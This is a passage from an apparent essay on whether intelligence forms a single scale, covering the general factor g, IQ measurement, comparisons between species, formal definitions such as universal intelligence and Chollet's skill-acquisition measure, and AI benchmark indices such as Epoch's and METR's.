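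Van der Maas and colleagues propose mutualism as an alternative to a general factor. In mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make the memory more efficient. They compare the mind to a lake. If some lakes had clearer water, more fish and more kinds of plant than others, an ecologist would look for how these support one another before supposing that a general factor explained them all.

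In the model, each ability *x* grows towards a limit *K* set by its own resources, and the other abilities raise that limit:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *a* is the speed of growth, *M* is the strength of the help that one ability gives another, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when each ability equals its own *K* plus the help from the rest. If two abilities help each other equally, and their *K*s vary independently and by the same amount from person to person, the final abilities correlate at 2*M*/(1 + *M*²). An *M* of 0.306 again gives a correlation of 0.56.

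In the same equations, abilities that improve each other grow forever only if the effect is strong enough. If both *K*s are 100, each ability levels off at about 144 when *M* is 0.306 and at 1,000 when *M* is 0.9. When *M* is 1 or more, they never stop growing. Van der Maas and colleagues call unlimited growth "of course unrealistic" for people and keep *M* small enough to avoid it.

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory modifies Thomson's idea. Many different tests draw on executive processes, which keep attention on the goal and suppress distractions, while vocabulary or spatial skill matters only for some tests. A strong ability in one area can't make up for a failure in another. Someone who loses track of the goal half the time can't solve more than half of the verbal puzzles, however many words they know, and will have the same trouble with spatial puzzles. The executive processes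 act as a bottleneck, which is enough to make the scores correlate.

The theory was also designed to explain why the correlations between tests are weaker among people of higher ability, a finding Kovacs and Conway report in *What Is IQ?* (2019). They think able people seldom fail at the bottleneck, so the differences between them come mostly from specific skills. Even among people, then, a single number describes the top of the range less well than the bottom, which matters for attempts to extend the scale upwards.

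Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, fitted a modern version of Thomson's model and found it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two models imply radically different things about the brain. Choosing between such theories requires other evidence, such as evidence from brain damage or changes over time.

Brain damage is evidence against a single ability that people use for everything. Kovacs and Conway note that, depending on its location, an injury can harm verbal skill and spare spatial skill, or the reverse. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, compared such skills to two motors that run on one battery. The motors slow down together as the battery runs low, yet either can break without affecting the other. On this view, g is a quality that many parts of the brain share, such as speed or efficiency. Kovacs and Conway reply that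 the physical candidates for this quality explain too little of g. The condition of the brain's white matter, for instance, accounts for only about 10% of the variance in g.

### Is g an artefact?

In his essay, Shalizi goes further than the rival theories, arguing that finding a general factor is trivial because any set of positively correlated measurements must algebraically produce one. He generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times, and on average a single factor described 47% of the variance. He also found a leading factor in ten measurements of cars. It rose with price, weight, engine size and almost everything else except petrol mileage, and roughly reflected the car's size.

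Shalizi also simulated a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests, 1,000 people and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which were used in every test. One factor described 48% of the variance in the first run and 29% on average over a thousand runs. The first set of scores passed a standard statistical test for having just one factor, though Shalizi admits that real intelligence tests fail it. The simulation shows that the usual evidence for a single cause could appear when there is no such cause, but he doesn't offer the model as a picture of the mind.

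Shalizi adds that the correlations are positive because psychologists design tests that way, and reject any that don't correlate with the established ones. Dalliard (2013) answers this well in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post defending g. Several psychologists tried to build tests of separate abilities, but g still appeared in the scores. The 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, whose makers thought g had no psychological relevance, has 29 subtests, and every correlation between them is positive, from 0.05 to 0.73. When people in a study of separated twins took 42 tests from three unrelated batteries, all 861 correlations were positive.

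Dalliard is right that the positive manifold is a discovery about people, but it doesn't identify a cause, as Shalizi points out. Dalliard partly concedes this by arguing that the cause doesn't matter. Dalliard writes that height is just the sum of the lengths of many bones, but people still differ in height along one dimension. Likewise, even if Thomson's model were correct, people would still differ on an important dimension that one could call general intelligence.

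Ranking people by g is like ranking them by height, except that g depends on how much weight each test gets. Height needs no such weights because it is the combined length of bones that lie end to end. The weights in g come from the correlations in whatever group took the tests, and another group could give different weights. Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, an index that combines income, education and occupation. A high score on that index doesn't cause a person's high income, and on their theory a high g doesn't cause a person's high test scores.

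An index can still be useful, and this one is less arbitrary than it might seem. Wendy Johnson and colleagues extracted a g factor from each of the three batteries in the twin study and found the three factors statistically indistinguishable. This partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about rival formulas, because the formulas mostly agree for people who take a wide enough range of tests. The agreement isn't perfect. Dalliard puts the typical correlation between overall scores on different IQ tests at about 0.8. If scores follow bell curves, two tests correlated at that level would rank about one in five random pairs of people in opposite orders, partly because of measurement error.

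The index also predicts outcomes outside the tests. Dalliard cites a large British study in which g at age 11 explained about 59% of the differences in mathematics results some five years later, and about 18% in art and design. This supports ranking people by the index, but it doesn't show that raising one ability would raise the others.

### Abilities that rise separately

Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve problems in new situations, where learned skills and knowledge don't help. This is very close to what "ingenuity" means here. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people to find the pattern in a grid of shapes. Kovacs and Conway report that differences in fluid reasoning are statistically almost the same as differences in g. So among people who take these tests at one time, those with more general ability are nearly always better at unfamiliar puzzles too. But the puzzles are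 short and have a single correct answer, so success at them might not carry over to inventing something.

Average test scores rose during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect, but they rose much more for some abilities than for others. Kovacs and Conway cite gains of as much as 15 IQ points per generation on fluid reasoning, against two or three points in half a century on tests such as vocabulary and mental arithmetic. Two abilities can therefore be strongly correlated within each generation while one rises much faster than the other from one generation to the next. Some defenders of g reply that the Flynn effect has nothing to do with g, though this is disputed. Even if they are right, scores on fluid reasoning rose a great deal while vocabulary scores rose little.

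Studies of training show the same thing on a smaller scale. Dalliard cites a review of programmes that exercise working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People improved for a while at what they had practised, but not at anything else. Dalliard takes this as a sign that g is a central capacity that practice can't improve, but it could equally mean that there is no central capacity to train. The result is also some evidence against mutualism, in which improving one ability should help improve others, although a training course is short compared with the years of childhood that the model describes.

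An argument that intelligence will rise step by step depends on gains in one ability spreading to others. Correlations between abilities across people are poor evidence that gains spread this way. Tall people tend to have long arms and long legs, but an operation that lengthens the legs does not lengthen the arms.

### What an IQ number means

An IQ score shows where a person ranks in a population. Testers give a test to a large sample of people of the same age, then convert the raw marks so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average and higher than about 98% of people's scores. The word "quotient" comes from an older method, which divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100.

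Fortune (2017) reported that Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, predicted a computer with an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years. That is 9,900 points, or 660 standard deviations, above the average. On a bell curve, the cleverest of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and the share of people expected to reach 10,000 is one in a number with more than 94,000 digits. An IQ represents only a place in a population, and no place in a human population corresponds to 10,000. The score makes no more sense under the older method, by which a ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would have to perform like an average person aged 1,000.

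The figure of 660 standard deviations is a problem partly because IQ points can't be converted into a unit like the centimetre. If men average 175 centimetres in height with a standard deviation of 7, a man 660 standard deviations above the average would be about 48 metres tall. No such man could exist, but the figure makes sense because height has a unit of its own. Son later spoke of machines "10,000 times smarter" than the most intelligent person, according to Fortune (2024). That phrase and Chalmers's "10% smarter" make sense only if intelligence is measured on a ratio scale.

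The psychologist Joel Michell thinks that his field has never dealt with this problem. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) separates the task of showing that an attribute is a quantity, meaning that it has amounts that can stand in ratios to each other, from the task of building instruments to estimate those amounts. Michell argues that psychologists went straight to the instruments. They could do so because Stevens had defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. Michell (2008) points out in *Is psychometrics pathological science* that anyone who accepts this definition will count a procedure as measurement whether or not a quantity is involved.

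Michell had already called the study of mental measurement "a pathology of science" in 2000, because researchers had failed to test its central hypothesis, that mental attributes are quantities, and had hidden that failure. That is harsh, and the case of mineral hardness shows that the hypothesis isn't hopeless. In a review of a book by Michell, Shalizi notes that mathematicians have worked out what evidence would show that an attribute has the structure of a quantity. This makes the question a scientific one, but he adds that psychologists have conspicuously not taken it up.

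Alfred Binet, who devised the first successful intelligence scale, held a view close to Michell's. Michell (2012) cites a comment in which Binet said that his scale did not measure intelligence and only classified people in a hierarchy of intellectual qualities. In Stevens's terms, the scale is ordinal, so it can't show whether intelligence is growing quickly or slowly.

### A ladder of species

Hodos and Campbell (1969), in *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology*, complained that psychologists were still using the old idea of a ladder of animals with people at the top. Living species are the tips of a branching tree, and each has been evolving for as long as the others since their last common ancestor. Monkeys are not descended from cats, for example, so a comparison of a fish, a rat, a cat and a monkey does not show a series of stages on the way to a human being,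 even though it can look like one.

This removes one reason for believing in the ladder, but it doesn't show that species can't be ranked by intelligence. All animals can be ranked by body weight, even though that ranking has little to do with ancestry. Whether they can also be ranked by intelligence depends on how they perform.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a tool. Others were social, such as following a gaze or learning a solution by watching someone.

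| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33% |

The children were level with the chimpanzees on one kind of task and far ahead on the other. If intelligence were one quantity and the children had more of it, they should have been ahead on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from others, which later give them access to all the knowledge in their culture.

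Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected in 2008 that the comparison was unfair, because the children dealt with an experimenter of their own species and the apes did not. This could explain some of the gap on the social tasks, but not the equal scores on the physical ones. The equal scores depend on the age of the children tested. Older children would have beaten the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too, and the two sets of scores would then have looked more like higher and lower positions on one scale.

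On these averages the children are at least as good as the chimpanzees at both kinds of task, which is close to dominance. *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported a task on which a chimpanzee seemed to beat humans. Five numerals appeared scattered on a touch screen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu was right about 80% of the time and university students about 40%, although the students did about as well as Ayumu when the numerals stayed up for two-thirds of a second.

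Ayumu had practised far more than the students had. *Memory for the Order of Briefly Presented Numerals in Humans as a Function of Practice* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reported that two people reached Ayumu's level after training on the task. *Do Young Chimpanzees Have Extraordinary Working Memory?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010) reported that two trained people did better than Ayumu. One chimpanzee and a few volunteers are too few to settle how the species compare, but the claim that chimpanzees have the better memory no longer has much support. The case also shows how easily the effects of practice can be mistaken for a difference between kinds of mind.

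### General factors in other species

Other animals may have something like g. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) tested 56 mice on five learning tasks and found that a single factor accounted for 38% of the variance in their performance. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The Evolution of General Intelligence*, reviewed work of this kind and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They also warned that a statistical factor is not enough to establish a general ability, especially in primates, and proposed further tests.

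Later results have been weaker. Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?*, collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks, which averaged only 0.185. Part of the difference between animals and people may arise because animals are hard to test reliably, and measurement error lowers correlations. When Herrmann and colleagues (2010) went back to their chimpanzees and children to see how individuals differed, they found separate factors in both groups but no single general factor.

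All these factors describe how members of one species differ from each other. Kovacs and Conway illustrate this limit with a meteor strike that leaves one survivor. The survivor could still think but would have no g, because g exists only where people differ. They also imagine a puzzle with coloured shapes. Solving it requires colour vision, but if everyone taking the test can see colours, colour vision will not affect who does well and will not show up in any factor. Likewise, anything that all people share and chimpanzees lack will not show up in factors drawn from a study of people, however much it contributes to human intelligence.

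Two abilities that increase together within a species can even differ in opposite directions between species. Fit people tend to both run and swim faster than unfit people, but a salmon swims faster than nearly all people and can't run at all. Someone who measured only people might wrongly conclude that all animals can be ranked on a single scale of speed.

Ranking species requires data that compare one species with another. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence*, counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. After adjusting for how much each species had been studied, they found that all five measures were strongly correlated and that species with higher combined scores tended to have larger brains. This is fair evidence for a rough order among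 primates, which are close relatives with similar brains and hands. It doesn't show where an octopus or a crow would rank, and a factor computed from the benchmark scores of AI models would likewise depend on which models were included.

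## Mathematical definitions that give intelligence one value

A general factor depends on who took the tests and which tests they took. A mathematical definition could avoid this problem if it applied to any possible system and gave each one a value of its own.

### Universal intelligence

The best-known definition of this kind comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to reach goals in many different environments. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward each time. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. Games, puzzles and jobs can be modeled this way if the reward depends on how well the agent does.

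The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that a computer could follow to produce observations and rewards, possibly with some randomness.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total can't exceed 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that describes it.
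- Σ means that the products are added up over all such environments, of which there are infinitely many.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights must be unequal, because equal weights on infinitely many environments would have no finite total. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so Legg and Hutter think a measure of intelligence should reward the same preference.

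Suppose that there are only two environments, a guessing game and a maze, with unrealistically short programs.

| | Guessing game | Maze | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 3 bits | 5 bits | |
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 | |
| Expected reward of agent A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.078 |
| Expected reward of agent B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.081 |

A's score is 0.4/8 + 0.9/32. A is far better in the maze, but B scores slightly higher overall because the maze has only a quarter of the game's weight.

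The full definition ranks simple agents sensibly. From lowest to highest, it places an agent that acts at random, one that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, one with a longer memory, and one that also plans ahead. Deep Blue scores below even the simplest of these learners, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. Because much of the human brain is specialised for handling the human senses, they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

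No one can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The scale also has a maximum score, which is reached by AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run.

### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so *K* is defined relative to a reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. Suppose a different reference machine has an instruction for building mazes, so that the maze takes four bits instead of five. This one-bit change doubles the maze's weight and reverses the ranking, with A now scoring 0.106 and B 0.088.

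Any universal machine can simulate any other, so changing the machine lengthens every program by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the length of the simulator. These extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but they matter much more here because complexity is in the exponent. A 100-bit simulator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can depend on the machine, but expect little effect for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple.

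Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. In one environment they describe, the first action earns either the maximum reward forever or nothing. A suitable reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001. If AIXI would take the wrong action, an agent that is perfect under one machine is nearly the worst under another. Similarly, any strategy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one likes under some machine.

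Experience doesn't necessarily correct a bad choice of machine. If AIXI uses a machine that gives great weight to environments where any departure from a fixed routine brings zero reward forever, it will keep to the routine as long as the routine earns reasonably high rewards, and so never find out that the danger was imaginary. A system that only predicts is less vulnerable to a bad choice, because it receives the same data whatever it predicts, and changing the machine adds only a limited number of mistakes.

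Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness for excluding them. One proposal was to weight machines by how easily they simulate each other, but no stable weighting of this kind exists. Another is to accept only machines that can exchange programs with some trusted machine while adding little to their length, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine.

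They also proved that no agent dominates another over the full set of computable environments. If two agents behave differently, they choose different actions in some situation. One environment leads both agents into that situation, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. Another environment does the reverse, so each agent is better than the other somewhere. Any ranking of agents over all computable tasks therefore has to come from the weights given to the tasks.

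This doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. The agent that plans ahead scores higher than the agent that acts at random unless someone chooses the reference machine to reverse the result. A critic of a particular ranking needs a plausible machine that reverses it, and Leike and Hutter's examples are machines that are possible, not necessarily plausible. Their examples do refute the claim that computation by itself supplies neutral weights.

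Some critics also reject using Occam's razor to set the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that intelligence involves making good decisions in many environments, but does not accept that the razor shows how much each environment should count. The objection seems right, because simple explanations may be a good place to start when evidence is limited, but this doesn't show that success in simple environments matters more than success in complex ones.

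### The no-free-lunch theorem

With a finite number of problems, one could try to avoid choosing weights by counting every problem equally. The no-free-lunch theorems describe the result, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives a version for search. A problem assigns one of finitely many values to each of a finite set of points. A search method looks up the points one at a time, without repeats, and may use the values it has seen to choose the next point. After *m* lookups, it gets a score that depends only on the values it has found. The theorem is that, for any such scoring rule and any *m*, the total score over all possible problems is the same for every method.

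For example, suppose three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1 by opening two of them. There are eight ways to fill the boxes, and every method succeeds in six of them. Seeing what is in one box doesn't help to choose the next, because a 1 in the first is followed by a 0 in the second as often as by another 1.

The theorem has consequences that sound absurd. Someone looking for the lowest point does as well, on average over all possible landscapes, by going uphill as by going downhill. A similar theorem about learning implies that a scientist who always adopts the theory with the worst record of predictions does as well, on average over all possible worlds, as one who adopts the theory with the best record.

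The average is a poor test for this world because nearly all the problems included in the average have no pattern. With 1,000 boxes, fewer than one arrangement in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than a plain list of the contents. Learning is useless in a world without patterns, but in ours the past is often a good guide to the future, and people who use it do better. Wolpert stresses that the theorems don't imply that all problems should count equally. A method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on.

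To rank two learning methods, one has to assume something about which problems are likely. Assuming only that our world isn't uniform is not enough, because Wolpert proves that methods also tie when averaged over every possible distribution of problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) likewise concludes that no learning method that relies on data alone is universal. So the theorem rules out a ranking of minds that doesn't depend on the problems they face, but it allows one mind to be much better than another at the problems this world contains.

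The theorem also doesn't account for computing time. It compares methods after the same number of lookups, so it doesn't rule out an advantage for faster machines. In the example, a machine quick enough to open all three boxes finds a 1 in seven of the eight arrangements, while a slower one that opens only two succeeds in six, no matter which two it chooses.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, illustrates how closely human abilities fit particular problems. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point not yet visited. The two tasks are almost identical mathematically, but only finding a short route resembles the navigation that human brains evolved to do.

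### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, concluded from such cases that it makes no sense to measure all minds on one absolute scale. He defines intelligence relative to a chosen range of tasks, as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Leaving out some technical detail, each task contributes:

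value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The definition averages this over the tasks, and over the different ways in which training might go. Chollet measures most of the quantities against the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- Prior knowledge is the share of that program's information that the system contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, expressed as a share of the same total.
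- Generalisation difficulty is the share that is still missing if one has only the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples.
- Value is how much the person making the comparison cares about the task.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game, where value and skill are both 1, generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and prior knowledge is 0.1. If the first system needs 0.4 of experience, it scores 0.5/0.5, or 1. If the second needs 0.9, it scores 0.5/1.0, or 0.5. On this definition the first is twice as intelligent, even though they play equally well.

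Chollet treats skill as a product of intelligence. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably learn many other things. A machine's skill is weaker evidence of intelligence, because engineers can build in the knowledge or supply unlimited practice. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge number of video game situations, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored cases it could play superbly, mostly because of the engineer's intelligence, but it would have almost no ability to do anything else.

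This distinction is useful, but the definition oddly gives a score close to zero to a machine that already knew how to do a task before any training, because its generalisation difficulty would be close to zero. A machine built with a complete mastery of physics would get almost no credit for physics. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) deals with a similar problem in its own measure of efficiency, the useful structure a system gains per unit of physical work. A system that has stopped learning scores zero on that measure but may still be intelligent, so the paper uses a separate quantity for what the system has already acquired.

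Legg and Hutter had objected to including efficiency in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their example is about physical resources, while Chollet's formula counts information, but the example raises a similar doubt about prior knowledge. If two machines would respond in the same way to every situation they could meet, it seems strange to call one more intelligent because its makers had given it less knowledge.

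An intelligence explosion depends on skill at designing machines, however the designer acquired it. A machine that learned design from an immense number of examples might be excellent at it despite a low score, and a very efficient learner might never have had the chance to learn it.

Chollet acknowledges that the weights in his definition depend on the value placed on one range of tasks over another, which he calls "entirely subjective". He recommends using tasks that matter to people, since researchers cannot yet properly assess any others. He would also compare systems only if they can learn the same tasks, up to the same level of skill, from similar prior knowledge. Many pairs of minds do not meet these conditions, so his definition gives a single value within a chosen range of tasks but cannot rank all minds.

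The formula's denominator involves choices too. Chollet suggests that other versions might count computing, time, energy or risk. *A Matter of Time* (2026) divides the skill gained by the combined amounts of data, energy, development and time required, then multiplies by a figure for how well the system keeps itself in existence. Adding energy to time requires an exchange rate between joules and hours, which is another weight that someone has to choose.

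Like universal intelligence, Chollet's formula relies on shortest programs, which no general method can find. As a practical substitute, he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle gives about three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, which limits the effect of differences in prior knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

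### Ordinals and machines that design machines

The mathematician Samuel Alexander, who is not the Scott Alexander of the steroid example, proposed the measure of idealised agents by transfinite numbers. It uses the ordinals, which start with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The smallest ordinal greater than all of these is ω, which is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and still larger ordinals.

Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints only programs that already stand for ordinals stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. So a program that prints only the program for 0 stands for 1, and a loop that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω.

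Suppose an agent in an empty room spends eternity listing programs that it knows belong to this system. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than all those its listed programs represent. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* defends this measure by arguing that an agent can't keep reaching larger ordinals by repeating the same method. Each big advance requires the agent to notice a pattern in its earlier methods and invent a way to go beyond it. No agent can list every program in the system, so a higher intelligence is always possible.

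As noted earlier, a designer scores higher than its machine if it knows the machine's code and knows that the machine is truthful, or right in all its beliefs. The proof has five steps:

1. Since the designer knows the code, it can write a program *P* that prints everything the machine would ever list.
2. Since it knows that the machine is truthful, it knows that everything *P* prints belongs to the system.
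3. It therefore knows that *P* belongs to the system too.
4. *P* stands for the smallest ordinal above everything on the machine's list, which is the machine's own score.
5. The designer can put *P* on its own list, so its score is higher than the machine's.

The designer only has to paste the machine's code into *P* and reason about the result, without running the machine, so the argument still works if a simulation would take too long.

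A series of machines that each design the next in this way must also end, because ordinals can't decrease forever. A machine with a score of ω can only design one with a finite score. If that score is a billion, at most a billion more designs can follow.

The result depends on knowing both the machine's code and that the machine is truthful, and the second condition is doubtful. The 2019 paper argues that a designer who wants an intelligent machine will make sure that it believes no mathematical falsehoods. But a designer can try to do this without knowing whether they have succeeded. For example, an engineer who tries a thousand programs and keeps the one that does best on tests may have its complete code without knowing that all its beliefs are true, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

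In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), Samuel Alexander considers the objection that a machine could print a copy of itself. The copy would have the same score, which seems to contradict the theorem. Alexander replies that a machine of this idealised kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness, so it can't know that the copy is truthful.

The same reasoning suggests how a truthful machine that knows its own code could design a machine more intelligent than itself by this measure. It could make a copy of itself and add to the copy's knowledge the original's code and the fact that the original is truthful. Both additions are true, so the copy is also truthful. The copy then knows exactly what the theorem requires about the original, so it must have the higher score. However, the original can't know that the copy is truthful.

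The other large assumption is unlimited time. The measure counts everything an agent could work out in eternity, including whatever a designer could learn by studying its machine's code. Alexander grants that the machine may be faster than its designer and better at solving problems in practice. A machine that found in an hour what its designer would need a million years to find could still have the lower score. An intelligence explosion needs practical gains of this kind, and the theorem doesn't rule them out.

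Alexander mentions one more way around the result. Two machines could each write part of a third and keep their parts secret, so that neither knew the whole code. But if a single earlier machine designed both parents and could work out the code and truthfulness of their offspring, the offspring would score below that ancestor. Alexander compares the pattern to the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can reproduce forever without occasionally having two parents.

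Under the idealised conditions, a series of machines cannot continue forever if each must know the next one's code and know that the next one is truthful. This holds even if ordinals have nothing to do with intelligence. It limits how long a series can continue with complete, justified trust at every step, but not the abilities of machines whose designers accept some uncertainty.

### What a definition can settle

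Anyone can give minds a single score by choosing any list of tasks, assigning the tasks positive weights with a finite total, and adding up the weighted results. The sum ranks every system, and a system that does at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one always scores higher. The existence of such a formula therefore doesn't refute critics of a single scale, who can accept that there are many such formulas and deny that any one of them is privileged.

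The definitions can give the same agent very different scores. A machine with vast built-in knowledge and no ability to learn could do well in many environments, which would give it high universal intelligence, but it would score close to zero on Chollet's measure. An agent that only listed ordinals could have an enormous ordinal score and earn almost no reward in any environment. Chollet says his definition isn't meant to be the "one true" definition, and Alexander allows that intelligence may have several dimensions. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, call their measure objective, but this is hard to reconcile with their admission that rankings can depend on the reference machine.

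A formula could have a special claim to be the right one if it weighted problems by how often they occur. Those weights would be a matter of fact, but they would differ for a bat and a banker, and would change whenever a new technology changed the problems people face. A formula could also be right for a particular purpose. This option is more promising for the debate about an intelligence explosion, where the relevant purpose is designing better machines.

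None of the three definitions is specific to that purpose. In universal intelligence, designing an advanced machine is one complex environment among infinitely many. If the shortest program for that environment had 1,000 bits, the environment's weight would be about 1 in 10^301. A series of machines could therefore have ever higher universal intelligence without getting better at design. A definition can settle what "more intelligent" means, but we need evidence to tell whether machines that are more intelligent in that sense also build better successors.

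## What measurements of AI systems show

AI researchers can test a model far more thoroughly than psychologists can test a person, because a model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. The standard sets of questions and tasks, called benchmarks, range from school arithmetic to repairing software. Several groups have summarized each model's results as a single number. How much that number leaves out depends on whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, which is what Spearman asked about schoolchildren and their tests.

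### How a capability index works

A plain average of benchmark scores is little use for comparing AI models over long periods. Few models are tested on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark that separates one year's models may be too easy for the next year's. A benchmark can also be too hard to show differences between models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

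A capability index gets around this by putting models and benchmarks on the same scale. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from item response theory, a way of comparing students who sat exams of different difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

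- *C* is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the index.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, which grew out of Chollet's puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

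| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Benchmarks shared between models link the models to one another, so the method works even when many scores are missing. Ho and colleagues, who describe an earlier version of the index, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

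Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions, which Epoch AI fixes by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Stevens's terms this is at best an interval scale, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150.

Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, and that the scale has no maximum. The first claim depends on the formula used to fit the scores. If someone stretched the upper half of the scale and adjusted the formula's curves to match, the fit would be exactly as good, but gains that were equal on the old scale would no longer all be equal. The scores therefore determine the order of the models much more firmly than the distances between them.

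The formula also assumes that one number captures a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They made the assumption because it was simple and they wanted to see how well it worked. They also say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. The index therefore still depends on how benchmarks are weighted. A highly specialised model can also get a low index while being very capable in its own field, as Deep Blue would.

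### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

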